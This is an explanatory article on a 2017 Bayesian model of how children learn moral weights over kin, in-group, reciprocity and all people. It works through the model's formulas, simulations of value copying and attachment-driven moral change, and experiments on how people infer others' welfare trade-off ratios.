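# Learning a commonsense moral theory: a Bayesian model of how people acquire moral values

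## The learning problem and the model

Much of everyday morality concerns welfare trade-offs, choices in which one person gains and another loses. A manager can hire her brother or a better-qualified stranger; a family can spend its savings on itself or give some away. Children grow up able to judge such cases, including those involving people they have never met. *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, published in the journal *Cognition* in 2017 by Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mathematical model of how children might acquire this ability. The paper supported the model with computer simulations and included no data from human participants.

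"Learning a commonsense moral theory" uses "moral theory" in a narrow sense, to mean a set of weighted principles about how much other people's welfare counts, and describes this as only part of morality. The model has a formula for what it means to value other people and a method for an observer to infer another person's weights from that person's choices. Two motives, external and internal alignment, then lead the observer to change her own weights.

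### Few observations, many judgments

Societies differ in how much weight they give to different people's welfare. Some regard favouring a relative as corruption and others as a duty, so no child could be born with the right weights for every society, and she has to learn them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that she has little evidence to learn from. Adults rarely state general principles to young children. She mostly sees adults decide particular cases and is praised or punished for her own decisions. For example, she might see her father give up a Saturday to help his sister move house, then decline to lend a neighbour the car. The evidence is also noisy, because people who care about their neighbours sometimes refuse them on a bad day. The child still has to learn something general enough to settle a dispute between two strangers.

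Linguists call this kind of gap the "poverty of the stimulus". Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are too sparse to fix the grammar they end up with, so something already in the mind must supply the rest. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke adapted Chomsky's questions about language to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. The 2017 model uses a more specific idea from linguistics, "principles and parameters", which holds that all human languages share a set of principles with adjustable settings, and that a child learns her own language by fixing those settings. In the moral version, the kinds of relationship that matter are the same for everyone, but their weights vary by culture.

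Linguists still dispute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for grammar. Its premise is less precise for morality, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not count how many welfare trade-offs a child witnesses. But their model does not need a strong form of the argument. They treat as universal only the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight, and they leave open whether sensitivity to particular principles is innate or learned. On their account, children make up for the missing evidence mostly by inferring what is in other people's minds. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, a summary of his thesis, Kleiman-Weiner starts from the observation that nothing a child sees or hears carries explicitly moral information, and proposes that people fill this gap with mental models of what others intend, believe and want.

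Children do seem to reason this way about ordinary preferences. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, but cookies when the cookies were nearer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, discounting the choice that convenience could explain. In another experiment, two-year-olds saw two puppets refuse to help with a musical toy. They judged the puppet that had struggled to work the toy nicer than the one that had worked it on the first try, because a refusal is better evidence of indifference when helping would have been easy. Choices about snacks and toys are quite different from moral choices between kin and strangers, but the inference has the same form as the one in the moral model. Both infer what someone values from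 a choice and its downsides.

### From welfare to choices

The starting point is how good an outcome is for one person. Write Rᵢ(s) for the welfare that person i gets in state s, with pleasure, income, achievement and anything else that is good for her folded into a single number. A purely selfish person has a "level-0" moral theory:

U⁰ᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s)

She would never give up a little to bring someone else a lot, and she has no basis for dividing a benefit between two other people. Level 1 adds their utilities to hers:

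U¹ᵢ = (1−γᵢ)U⁰ᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼU⁰ⱼ

Person i's utility is recursive because it depends on other people's utilities. The parameter γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight she gives others relative to herself, and αᵢⱼ sets how much weight she gives person j in particular. An appendix to the paper extends the recursion to higher levels, where she also values the people whom j values.

So far she needs a separate α for everyone she might ever meet. The decisive step is to derive those numbers from relationships:

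αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i,j)

Each p is a moral principle, a type of relationship that gives a reason to value someone. The function fᵖ(i,j) equals 1 if that relationship holds between i and j and 0 otherwise, and wᵢᵖ is the weight that i puts on the principle. The remaining term, φᵢⱼ, is an attachment, a feeling for j personally that the principles do not account for. The weights are positive and sum to one, and γᵢ = 1−wᵢˢᵉˡᶠ, where wᵢˢᵉˡᶠ is the weight on self. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use six principles.

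| Principle | When it applies | Can a learner see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self | i and j are the same person | Yes |
| Kin | i and j are relatives | Yes |
| In-group | They share an affiliation, such as nationality or religion, that their culture treats as morally relevant | Yes |
| All people | i and j are any two different people | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | They have a cooperative tie of their own, as friends or neighbours may | No, she must infer it |
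| Indirect reciprocity | Both belong to a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | No, she must infer it |

Ties of indirect reciprocity are transitive because they rest on membership of one community, but ties of direct reciprocity are not. Ann may have a direct tie with Ben, and Ben with Carl, while Ann and Carl have none. In the model, either kind of tie is one more reason to count the other person's welfare, and people do not plan for future returns.

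People do not always choose what they value most, so the model makes better options more probable without making them certain. Where outcomes are uncertain, the actor averages her utility over them to get an expected utility, EU. The probability that she takes action a in state s is then

P(a|s) = exp(β·EU(a,s)) / Σₐ′ exp(β·EU(a′,s))

where the sum runs over all the actions open to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the best option more and more reliably.

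Suppose an actor has weights of 0.5 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on in-group and 0.1 on all people, with no special attachments and a γ of 0.5. She can give up 4 units of welfare to give someone else 12, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If the other person is her brother and belongs to her in-group, the kin, in-group and "all people" principles apply, so α is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 and helping is worth −0.5×4 + 0.5×0.5×12 = +1. If the other person is a stranger from an out-group, only "all people" applies, so α is 0.1 and helping is worth −2 + 0.6 = −1.4. With β = 1, she helps her brother with probability 0.73 and the stranger with probability 0.20. The paper's simulations use β = 5, which would change these probabilities to 0.993 and 0.0009, so the simulated actors are much more consistent than this one.

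Concern for others enters the model twice, once through γ and once through α. An impartial actor with weights of 0.5 on self and 0.5 on all people treats everyone else alike, but she values a unit of a stranger's welfare at 0.5×0.5 = 0.25, half as much as a unit of her own. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* describes γ = 0.5 as weighing oneself equally with others, which is true only when α is 1. To value a stranger's welfare as much as her own, she would have to reduce her weight on self to about 0.38 and put all the rest on all people. Counting concern for others twice doesn't change how she ranks other people against one another, but it means the weights don't give the rate at which she would trade her welfare for theirs.

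### Running the model backwards

The choice rule goes from weights to choices. A learner has the choices and wants the weights, and Bayes' rule turns the one into the other. It makes the probability of a hypothesis after an observation proportional to its probability beforehand (the "prior") times the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights)

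Suppose a child is sure that an adult has either the parochial weights (the first set above, which favour kin and in-group) or the impartial weights, and thinks the two equally likely. At β = 1, the candidates differ in only one respect.

| Candidate | Probability of paying 4 to give in-group kin 12 | Probability of doing so for an out-group stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial: self 0.5, kin 0.3, in-group 0.1, all people 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
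| Impartial: self 0.5, all people 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the child sees the adult help a stranger once, the probability of the impartial candidate rises from 0.50 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.20) = 0.79. A second such act raises it to 0.93. If the adult had refused the first time, it would have fallen to 0.25. Seeing the adult help her brother changes nothing, because both candidates make this equally likely. A child who saw only kindness within the family, no matter how much of it, would not learn whether it extended to outsiders.

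The child could distinguish the two candidates by watching another kind of choice, which makes up half of the decisions in the model. In these, the actor gives a benefit to one of two other people without losing anything herself. Suppose the adult can give either 10 units to her brother or 20 to the stranger. Under the parochial candidate, these options are worth 2.5 and 1 to the adult, so she picks her brother with probability 0.82. Under the impartial candidate, they are worth 2.5 and 5, and she picks him with probability 0.08. If the child starts with even odds, seeing the adult pick her brother once raises the probability of the parochial candidate to 0.92. Because a single utility function covers both kinds of decision, the learner can combine evidence from them and never needs to see the same decision twice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast this with classic reinforcement learning,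 in which a learner needs many examples of the same decision.

### Group norms and hidden ties

Outside a worked example, the learner has to consider every possible combination of weights for many people at once, and she has seen most of those people only a few times. A hierarchical model helps by letting her use what she learns about some people to make guesses about others. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain the idea with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag is all black or all white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble alone is weak evidence about the rest, but she has learned from the earlier bags that bags are uniform, so she can reasonably bet that the others are black too. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the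 contents of each bag and, at a higher level, the pattern across bags at the same time. When Kemp and colleagues fixed the higher level in advance, so that their model could learn only about individual bags, 20 earlier bags gave it no information about a new one.

In the moral model each person's weights correspond to the contents of a bag, and the upper level is the group:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(Wᵍₙₒᵣₘ, Σᵍ)

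The weights of each member of group g vary around a group norm, the average weights in that group, with a spread given by Σᵍ. The weights are then rescaled to be positive and sum to one. The learner does not know the norm in advance, so she estimates it jointly with the individuals' weights. A choice by one member therefore sharpens her estimate of the norm, which in turn sharpens her estimates of the other members' weights. When she meets someone new from a familiar group, she uses the norm as her first guess of that person's weights.

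The simulated learner learns less at the upper level of the hierarchy than the person with the marbles does. She can discover that two groups have different averages, but the model uses the same fixed spread for every group, so she cannot discover that members of one group agree with each other more than members of another do. In the marble example, a single marble is so informative because the person has learned how uniform the bags are. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their particular distributions provisional and commit themselves only to the hierarchical structure. A learner who also estimated the spread would be a natural extension.

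She also has to work out who is tied to whom. She is assumed to see kinship and group membership but not reciprocal ties between third parties, so the full calculation sums over every pattern of ties that could lie behind the choices. For indirect reciprocity, each person belongs to the cooperative community with a prior probability of 0.5 in the simulations, and two people have the tie only if both belong. For direct reciprocity, the prior is meant to favour few ties. The printed formula includes a factor of λ exp(λf) for each pair, which would make ties more likely as λ grows, but the accompanying text says that a higher λ makes them less likely. The exponent seems to be missing a minus sign. *Discovering Structure by Learning Sparse Graphs* (Lake and Tenenbaum, 2010), the source cited for this prior, includes the minus sign, and there a larger parameter value does give sparser connections.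 With the sign restored and λ = 1, as in the simulations, a tie between any two people starts out about 0.37 times as probable as its absence.

In the example of the adult and the stranger, the figure of 0.93 depends on the two really being strangers. If they might be friends, two acts of help are weaker evidence of impartial values. The authors raise a harder version of this problem. Someone who is kind to a few members of an out-group may have little in-group bias, or may be strongly biased but fond of those few. The authors' inference formula can attribute the kindness to a reciprocal tie, but it has no separate term for the actor's private attachments. A learner using it would therefore sometimes mistake affection for particular people for impartial values.

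Learning a few weights for each person is much easier than learning every individual value. Among 20 people there are 20×19 = 380 separate values of α, one for how much each person values each of the others. Six weights per person make 120, of which only 100 are free to vary because each person's weights sum to one. The difference is greater when a newcomer arrives. A learner who tracks individual values then has 40 more to find, 20 for how the others regard him and 20 for how he regards them. If she tracks weights instead, she can predict how the others will treat him, apart from any reciprocal ties, once she knows whose relative he is and which group he belongs to. She can start her estimate of his own weights from his group's norm. Abstract knowledge is faster to learn than particulars here because many observations give evidence about the same few weights, provided that people really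 do follow the six principles. Kemp and colleagues found that in general either can come first, depending on the task and the data.

### What the representation leaves out

A learner with this model can discover only what its formulas can express, and they cannot express some familiar moral ideas, such as values that are not quantities of someone's welfare. The *Morality* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions eating disapproved food and privately thinking bad thoughts about someone, which people may condemn even though nobody seems to be harmed. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* allows that purity could be one component of welfare, but a breach of purity would then have to count as a loss to somebody, on the same scale as hunger or lost wages. The paper acknowledges that people sometimes behave as if they measured value on several scales that cannot be converted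 into one another.

Relationships are either present or absent, so a second cousin counts as kin exactly as much as a son does, unless an attachment distinguishes them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, relaxes this for reciprocity. In its model, an agent values another's payoff in proportion to how strongly she believes the other values people the way she does, so her concern can change gradually with new evidence.

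The model leaves out two forms of fairness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues state that it has no notion of proportionality, which judgments about merit, effort and punishment require. It also has no term for equality. The formula adds up utilities, so an actor who values two people equally is indifferent between giving them 10 each and giving one of them 20 and the other nothing. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, explain why such an omission matters to a learner as well as to the actor. When a utility function lacks a term for some motive, its other terms pick up that motive's effect, and the estimates can be stable but misleading. A learner using the 2017 formula would mistake someone who gives because she is uncomfortable having more than others for someone who puts a high weight on all people. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate functions on people's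 choices between pairs of payoffs, and the form they selected had terms for inequality and allowed sensitivity to grow more than proportionally with the amounts at stake.

Weights also stay the same across situations. The authors' own counterexample is a parent who may properly favour her child on most days but owes every child equal care while acting as a school chaperone. And in the main model acts matter only through their results. Prohibitions such as "do not lie" appear in an appendix, which subtracts a penalty from level-0 utility:

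U⁰ᵢ(s,a) = Rᵢ(s) − δᵢDᵢ(a)

Here Dᵢ(a) measures how badly act a breaks a rule that person i cares about, and δᵢ is the weight she gives to the breach. Since her utility depends partly on other people's, she also gives some weight to the rules of those she values. The simulated decisions involve only amounts of welfare, so this term does not affect them. A learner whose model lacked the term, on seeing a woman refuse to lie for her brother's benefit, would conclude that she cared little about him.

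## What the simulations show about moral learning and moral change

### Recovering other people's weights

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model on an artificial society of 20 agents in two groups of ten. Each agent has one relative. A simulated learner watches the agents make both kinds of decision, with new amounts each time. When an agent can help another at a loss to itself, the loss averages 10 units and the benefit 20.

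The learner sees much more of her relatives and her own group than of outsiders. In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) reports how often one learner saw each agent act.

| Total observations | Kin (2 agents) | Rest of in-group (8) | Out-group (10) | Average per out-group member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 223 | 212 | 65 | 6.5 |
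| 1,000 | 457 | 423 | 120 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 882 | 860 | 258 | 26 |

The learner soon has good estimates for her kin and the rest of her group, but she remains quite uncertain about the out-group. She quickly works out who belongs to the wider cooperative community, which takes only one yes-or-no answer per agent. She is slower to find direct ties and makes more mistakes about them, because there are 190 possible pairs and few of them have one.

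Whether these data are "sparse", as the paper calls them, depends on whom the learner is trying to understand. A child who witnessed one welfare trade-off a day would need sixteen months to see 500 and about five and a half years to see 2,000. The simulated actors are also very consistent, so each observation is more informative than one of a real adult would be. But only 65 of the 500 observations are of out-group members, with four to twelve of each. The learner can pool these to estimate the out-group's norm, but what she knows about her own group doesn't help, because the model estimates each group's norm separately.

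She also has an advantage that no child has, because the six principles and the choice rule she assumes are exactly the ones that generated the behaviour she sees. Her success therefore shows that the inference works if people are as the model describes them. The published runs include no learner who ignores groups, so they don't show how much of her speed comes from the hierarchy.

### Copying the people one values

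A learner who knows what others value still has to settle on values of her own. The model gives her two meta-values, or preferences about which values to hold. The first, external alignment, is a preference for weights close to those of the people she values. If i is the learner, ŵᵢ her current weights and wᵢ the weights she is considering, she maximises

U_external(wᵢ | ŵᵢ) = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(ŵᵢ) Σₚ (wᵢᵖ − wⱼᵖ)²

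The inner sum measures how far her new weights would be from person j's. The factor αᵢⱼ, which is how much she values j at present, makes that distance count for more when j matters more to her. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on each principle:

wᵢᵖ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼwⱼᵖ / Σⱼ αᵢⱼ

The learner's weights are an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much she values them. Suppose she values her caregiver at 4 and one other person at 1, and their in-group weights are 0.6 and 0.1. Her own in-group weight becomes (4×0.6 + 1×0.1)/5 = 0.5.

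As long as the learner values nobody negatively, copying alone never produces a weight outside the range that already exists in the society, because an average can't be higher than its highest number or lower than its lowest. If she valued the second person at −1, the same formula would give (2.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.77, and she would end up more devoted to her in-group than anyone she had met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define α as between 0 and 1, which would exclude this case, but their later simulations of hatred use negative attachments.

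The learner's new weights also change whom she values, and so whom she copies next. An infant might begin attached only to her caregiver. She adopts the caregiver's weights, which lead her to value other members of the group, and their weights then enter her average. Suppose she comes to value ten members of her group, including the caregiver, at 0.4 each. If her attachment adds 0.1 to the caregiver's value, the caregiver contributes 12% of the average. That share rises to 28% if the attachment adds 1, and to 74% if it adds 10.

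The simulations used these three strengths, with each of the 20 agents acting as caregiver to one learner. Learners with the weakest attachment ended up near their group's average, and those with the strongest took on their caregiver's weights almost unchanged. In a second set of runs, each learner was also attached to a moral exemplar, a saint-like figure who put high weights on indirect reciprocity and all people. When the attachment to the exemplar was as strong as the one to the caregiver, learners mixed the two sets of values. When it was ten times as strong, they mostly adopted the exemplar's. The formula does not favour good exemplars, and the authors note that a demagogue could narrow his followers' values in the same way.

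### Fitting values to feelings

If everyone in a society is parochial, copying cannot make anyone impartial. The second meta-value, internal alignment, is meant to explain how new values could arise. It is a preference for principles that agree with one's feelings about particular people:

U_internal(wᵢ | ŵᵢ) = −Σⱼ [αᵢⱼ(ŵᵢ) − Σₚ wᵢᵖfᵖ(i,j)]²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner values j, including any attachment φᵢⱼ. The second is how much she should value j under her new principles. Maximising the expression is the same as fitting a least-squares regression, with her feelings as the data and her moral weights as the coefficients.

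Suppose a learner puts a weight of 0.1 on all people and 0.5 on her in-group, so she values each of five in-group members at 0.6 and each of five out-group members at 0.1. She then forms an attachment of strength 1 to one of the outsiders, which raises his value to 1.1. The out-group average rises to (4×0.1 + 1.1)/5 = 0.3, while the in-group average stays at 0.6. Before any rescaling, the weights that best fit these averages are 0.3 on all people and 0.3 on the in-group, so she now values the other four outsiders, whom she may never have met, at 0.3 instead of 0.1.

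The principles never account for all of her feeling for her friend, because the formula adds the attachment on top of whatever the principles already give. After the first step she values her friend at 1.3, and a second step moves the weights to 0.5 on all people and 0.1 on in-group. Only the limits on the weights, or the influence of other people's values, would stop the process. A single friendship can therefore change someone's principles a great deal in this model, arguably more than it does in life.

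Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguish "loving a saint" from "loving a sinner". Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's impartial weights. Someone who loves a sinner can't learn impartiality by copying him, but she may still broaden her principles to include him. Their literary example is Huckleberry Finn, whose bond with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the racial loyalties he grew up with.

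In the simulation, a learner surrounded by parochial people formed one new attachment, and her weights shifted towards a principle that covered that person. If the person was in her group, weight moved from the kin principle to the in-group principle. If the person was outside her group but in the wider cooperative community, her weight on indirect reciprocity rose. If the person was in neither, only the all-people principle covered them, and her weight on it became high.

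The contrast between saint and sinner is less sharp in the equations. Any attachment also enters the formula for external alignment, so a learner who loves a sinner will to some extent copy him. The formula averages conflicting weights, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the sinner's weights cannot be copied because they conflict with those of other people she values. In their simulation the sinner had the same parochial values as everyone else, so copying him made no difference. Copying a selfish sinner would have pulled the learner towards selfishness, while her affection for him pulled her towards impartiality.

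Hatred has the opposite effect, narrowing the learner's moral values. Suppose a learner values all ten people at 0.5, through a single weight on all people, and then comes to hate one outsider with strength −1. The out-group's average falls to 0.3, so her best-fitting weights become 0.3 on all people and 0.2 on in-group. She then places less value on the other four outsiders, though they did nothing. In the paper's simulations, a learner who hated a member of her own group shifted her weight to kin and direct reciprocity, while one who hated an outsider from the cooperative community put more weight on her in-group. These learners lived among impartial people, so they could not have copied the narrower values from others.

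Changing one's principles is only one way to remove an inconsistency. A father who regards gay people as an out-group and then learns that his child is gay may revise his view of the whole group. Or he may decide that his child is an exception, or love the child less. The paper mentions both alternatives but simulates only the revision of weights.

### Change over generations

To study a society's values over time, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated successive generations of learners. Each generation watches the previous one, infers its weights, and then settles on weights of its own.

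They first introduced an impartial exemplar into a parochial society for one generation. Values shifted immediately, and shifted more when he influenced 75% of the agents than when he influenced 25%. The shift lasted after he was gone but did not grow, and they expect that it might eventually fade. When later generations remembered him and stayed attached to him, values continued to move. We would expect this from averaging, because each generation includes the remembered exemplar in its average.

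The next runs had no exemplar. In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of the agents formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver, and both kinds of alignment were active. The agents chose this person at random in some runs and in proportion to how often they interacted in others. The third column below is a rough estimate of how many attachments crossed the group boundary. It assumes that half did when agents chose at random, and that 13%, the out-group's share of the learner's first 500 observations, did when they chose by contact.

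| Agents forming an attachment | Choice of person | Cross-group attachments per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 agent) | Random | 0.5 | Very little lasting change |
| 15% (3 agents) | Random | 1.5 | Complete shift to impartial values, after many generations |
| 25% (5 agents) | Random | 2.5 | Impartial values dominate after three generations |
| 5% (1 agent) | By contact | 0.1 | Almost no change |
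| 25% (5 agents) | By contact | 0.6 | Impartial values overtake parochial ones after about ten generations |

The speed of change closely follows the third column. On this estimate, five agents who choose by contact have only slightly more effect than one agent who chooses at random. The total amount of new affection in the society matters less than the amount that crosses the boundary. The slow crossover in the last row is less certain than the other results because the plotted runs stop at generation 9.

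Values hardly changed when internal alignment was switched off, no matter how many attachments the agents formed. This follows from the averaging formula, because in a society without impartial people there is nobody to copy impartial values from.

The simulated agents act on every inconsistency between their feelings and their principles, but people often don't. Many men have loved their wives and daughters without concluding that women should have equal rights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may fail to notice such a conflict, have selfish reasons to ignore it, or see no conflict because they think those they love rightly occupy a different position. They suggest that people may have to experience an inconsistency repeatedly before it changes their values, and that a novel such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* can have this effect on its readers. The simulations set attachments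 by hand and include none of these factors.

### Is there a moral ratchet?

A last set of simulations started with an impartial society and gave its members new attachments, mostly within their own groups. Their values did not become more parochial. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hypothesise a "moral ratchet effect", in which new attachments can make a society more impartial, but new attachments to the in-group don't reverse the change. They reason that an impartial person already values the members of her in-group, so growing fond of one of them creates no inconsistency.

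That explanation does not fit the paper's formula, in which an attachment always leaves a gap of φ between feeling and principle, whoever the attachment is to. If a learner values all ten people at 0.5 and forms an attachment of 1 to somebody in her in-group, the in-group's average rises to 0.7, and the best fit now includes an in-group weight of 0.2, up from zero. In the paper's single-learner runs, an attachment within the group also moved a parochial learner's weights from kin to in-group.

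The stability must therefore have another source, and copying seems the most likely one. An impartial learner values everyone, so she copies the impartial weights of the whole society, whereas a parochial learner copies mainly her own group. Some attachments may also have been to outsiders. "Learning a commonsense moral theory" describes attachments in one place as specifically within the in-group and in another as proportional to contact, which would have included a few outsiders.

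Even if the result is sound, it covers only positive attachments. The paper limits its claim accordingly, but the word "ratchet" suggests a stronger one. The hatred runs show that a single negative attachment can narrow an impartial learner's values, and a demagogue could do so by example. The paper reports no generational runs with negative attachments or demagogues, so it gives no reason to expect impartial values to survive a war or a campaign of vilification.

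### Learning from outcomes instead

In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) model moral learning as driven by whether caring about other people turns out well, which plays no role in the 2017 model. Their agents hold a separate moral weight for each kind of stakeholder and adjust it by reinforcement learning, comparing the outcome of a decision with what they expected. If considering strangers' welfare leads to a better result than expected, the weight on strangers goes up, and if the result is worse, it goes down. In the simplest rule of this type, the change is proportional to the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. With a learning rate of 0.1, an exchange that yields 5 when the agent expected 2 would raise the weight by 0.3.

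Spiteri (2026), in *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers*, gives an everyday example. Someone who buys a used bicycle online and receives it has a small reason to care more about strangers, while someone whose seller disappears with the money has a reason to care less. Markets give people many pleasant surprises from strangers they would otherwise have no reason to deal with. The simulations therefore compare a market environment that rewards cooperating with strangers with a non-market environment that rewards exploiting them.

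Spiteri and his co-authors report that this mechanism is enough to reproduce two patterns found in people. One comes from the dictator game, in which a participant receives some money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Across 15 small-scale societies, people who relied more on market exchange gave more. The other comes from *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism*, for which Baldassarri (2020) scattered 5,980 stamped, addressed letters across 188 Italian communities and counted how many passers-by posted. The return rate was 37.8% in the north and 18% in the south. It was higher where more people were in the workforce, where private employment was more common relative to public, and where the economy had grown faster during industrialisation. Passers-by posted 29.6% of the letters addressed to ordinary Italian names and 30.4% of those addressed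 to Mohamed Hassan, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The fit is less impressive than it may sound. Baldassarri states that her design does not permit causal conclusions, so the model reproduces a correlation whose cause is unknown. The direction of the result also follows largely from the set-up, because agents who learn from rewards will come to favour strangers when they are rewarded for it. The main question is whether people outside markets benefit from exploiting strangers, as the simulation assumes.

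The 2017 model could probably produce the same patterns. If trade brings people into contact with outsiders and they grow fond of some of them, internal alignment would raise the weight they place on all people. An Italian who places a high weight on all people and little on the in-group would treat the two sets of letters alike. A simulation tests whether a mechanism is enough to generate a pattern, and many plausible explanations fail that test once they are written as equations. Passing it doesn't show that people use the mechanism, though, and here two quite different mechanisms seem to pass.

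Observing people could help distinguish the two explanations. According to Spiteri and colleagues, a trader who profits from strangers without coming to like any of them should care more about strangers, but the trader has no attachment to trigger internal alignment. A volunteer who loses time and money helping a refugee, but becomes close to them, has the attachment without the profit. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Lieder, describes four relevant experiments. Participants came to rely more on either moral rules or cost-benefit reasoning, depending on which had previously led to consequences they saw as morally better. People therefore seem to learn from moral outcomes, although these experiments concern how people decide, not how much a stranger counts.

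## Experiments on how people infer and adopt values

Several experiments test parts of the 2017 model or closely related models. In some, people predict a partner's choices, which shows whether they can infer how much one person values another. Others study rule learning, which bears on the prohibitions in the model's appendix. Experiments on social influence come closest to testing external alignment. Another set supports the rival idea that people learn from the outcomes of their decisions.

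### Inferring how much someone cares

In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) tested whether people can estimate how much someone values them from just two of that person's choices. Each participant met ten partners, who repeatedly chose between money for themselves and money for the participant. After seeing two of a partner's choices, the participant estimated how likely the partner was to give them the money in five other choices. For example, after seeing a partner give her $31 instead of keeping $12, a participant might estimate the chance that he would give her $30 instead of keeping $27.

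The researchers compared these predictions with those of an ideal observer, a program that draws the best statistical conclusions it can from the same two choices. The program assumes that a partner maximises, with some noise,

U = own payoff + WTR × participant's payoff

The welfare trade-off ratio (WTR) is how much the partner values a dollar for the participant relative to a dollar for himself. For a single pair of people, the 2017 utility function gives a WTR of γα/(1−γ). In the earlier worked example, the parochial adult had a WTR of 0.5 for her brother and 0.1 for the stranger.

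Five partners gave both times and five took both times. The generous ones each gave up $14 in total to deliver about $125. The selfish ones each gained $60 and cost the participant $35. Within each group, the partners differed in how much their choices revealed, as four of the ten show.

| Partner | One choice | The other choice | WTR the ideal observer inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives $29 instead of keeping $29 | Gives $96 instead of losing $15 | 1.53 |
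| E | Gives $35 instead of keeping $5 | Gives $90 instead of keeping $9 | 1.04 |
| F | Keeps $50 instead of giving $29 | Keeps $10 instead of giving $6 | 0.36 |
| J | Keeps $1 instead of giving $35 | Keeps $59 instead of giving $0 | −0.49 |

Partner J took $1 when the participant could have had $35, so his welfare tradeoff ratio (WTR), the weight he gives the participant's welfare relative to his own, is probably below 1/35, or about 0.03. Partner F's choices show only that his WTR is probably below about 1.7, which is true of most people. Someone who only added up gains and losses would make the same predictions for both partners.

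Quillien and his co-authors recruited 100 people online for their first study and 100 undergraduates for their second. After excluding those who failed checks on attention or understanding, they analysed data from 63 and 67 participants. Across the 50 predictions, participants' average answers correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.978 in the first study and 0.988 in the second. These correlations slightly overstate the model's success, because averaging removes individual errors and because anyone who expects generous people to give again, and expensive gifts to be rarer, will make predictions close to the ideal observer's. The median participant's correlation in the first study was 0.86. But the ideal observer's estimates also predicted how participants distinguished between partners with the same totals, which simple tallying can't explain.

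Participants were also angrier with selfish partners who seemed to value them less, although every selfish partner had cost them the same amount. With the totals held constant, a drop of one standard deviation in inferred WTR was associated with a rise in anger of 0.44 standard deviations in the first study and 0.73 in the second. Gratitude depended almost entirely on whether the partner had given, perhaps because more than half of the ratings for generous partners were at the top of the scale.

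The money was hypothetical and participants knew that a computer had generated their partners, so the studies measure reasoning about generosity better than reactions to a real slight. They also test only the first step of the 2017 model. Each partner was a separate individual, so what participants learned about one could not help them judge the next, and there was no group norm to discover. Participants judged how much each partner valued them, whereas the child in the model mostly watches how adults treat other people.

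Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, did study judgments about third parties. In their task, one person takes snacks from a shared supply and leaves the rest for someone else, and participants judge how much the first person cares about the second. The Bayesian model again gives the chooser a weight on each person's reward, and it also includes what the chooser knows about the other's tastes. Someone who leaves only doughnuts for a colleague who hates them, for example, may be selfish or may just not know. Across four experiments, the model captured people's judgments, while simpler models without this information did not.

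The first version of that model added up the value of each snack, so when the chooser didn't know the other person's tastes, leaving two doughnuts counted as just as considerate as leaving a doughnut and a cupcake. People see the mixed pair as more considerate. The researchers fixed this by making each further snack of the same kind worth less. If the first snack of a kind is worth 1 unit on average and the second is worth half as much, two of a kind are worth 1.5 units and a mixed pair is worth 2. People's inferences about kindness therefore depend on assumptions about what is good for the recipient. The 2017 simulations include these assumptions as preset amounts of welfare.

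Stanley and colleagues had participants play repeated dictator games in which the chooser picks one of two fixed pairs of payoffs. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Participants alternated between choosing for themselves and predicting a counterpart's choice, so the researchers could estimate people's own preferences separately from their beliefs about other people's preferences. Participants also predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had set in advance.

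A Bayesian model with continuous weights predicted the participants' answers better than non-Bayesian alternatives. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted people into a limited number of types. This supports the 2017 paper's assumption that a learner represents another person by graded weights, at least when learning about one stranger at a time.

Most people gave a stranger's payoff a low but reliably positive weight, about one-ninth of the weight they gave their own. Taken alone, that ratio gives a WTR of about 0.11, close to the parochial adult's 0.1 for an out-group stranger and far below the impartial actor's 0.5. But it doesn't fully describe how people traded their own payoff against a stranger's, because the fitted utility function also includes inequality.

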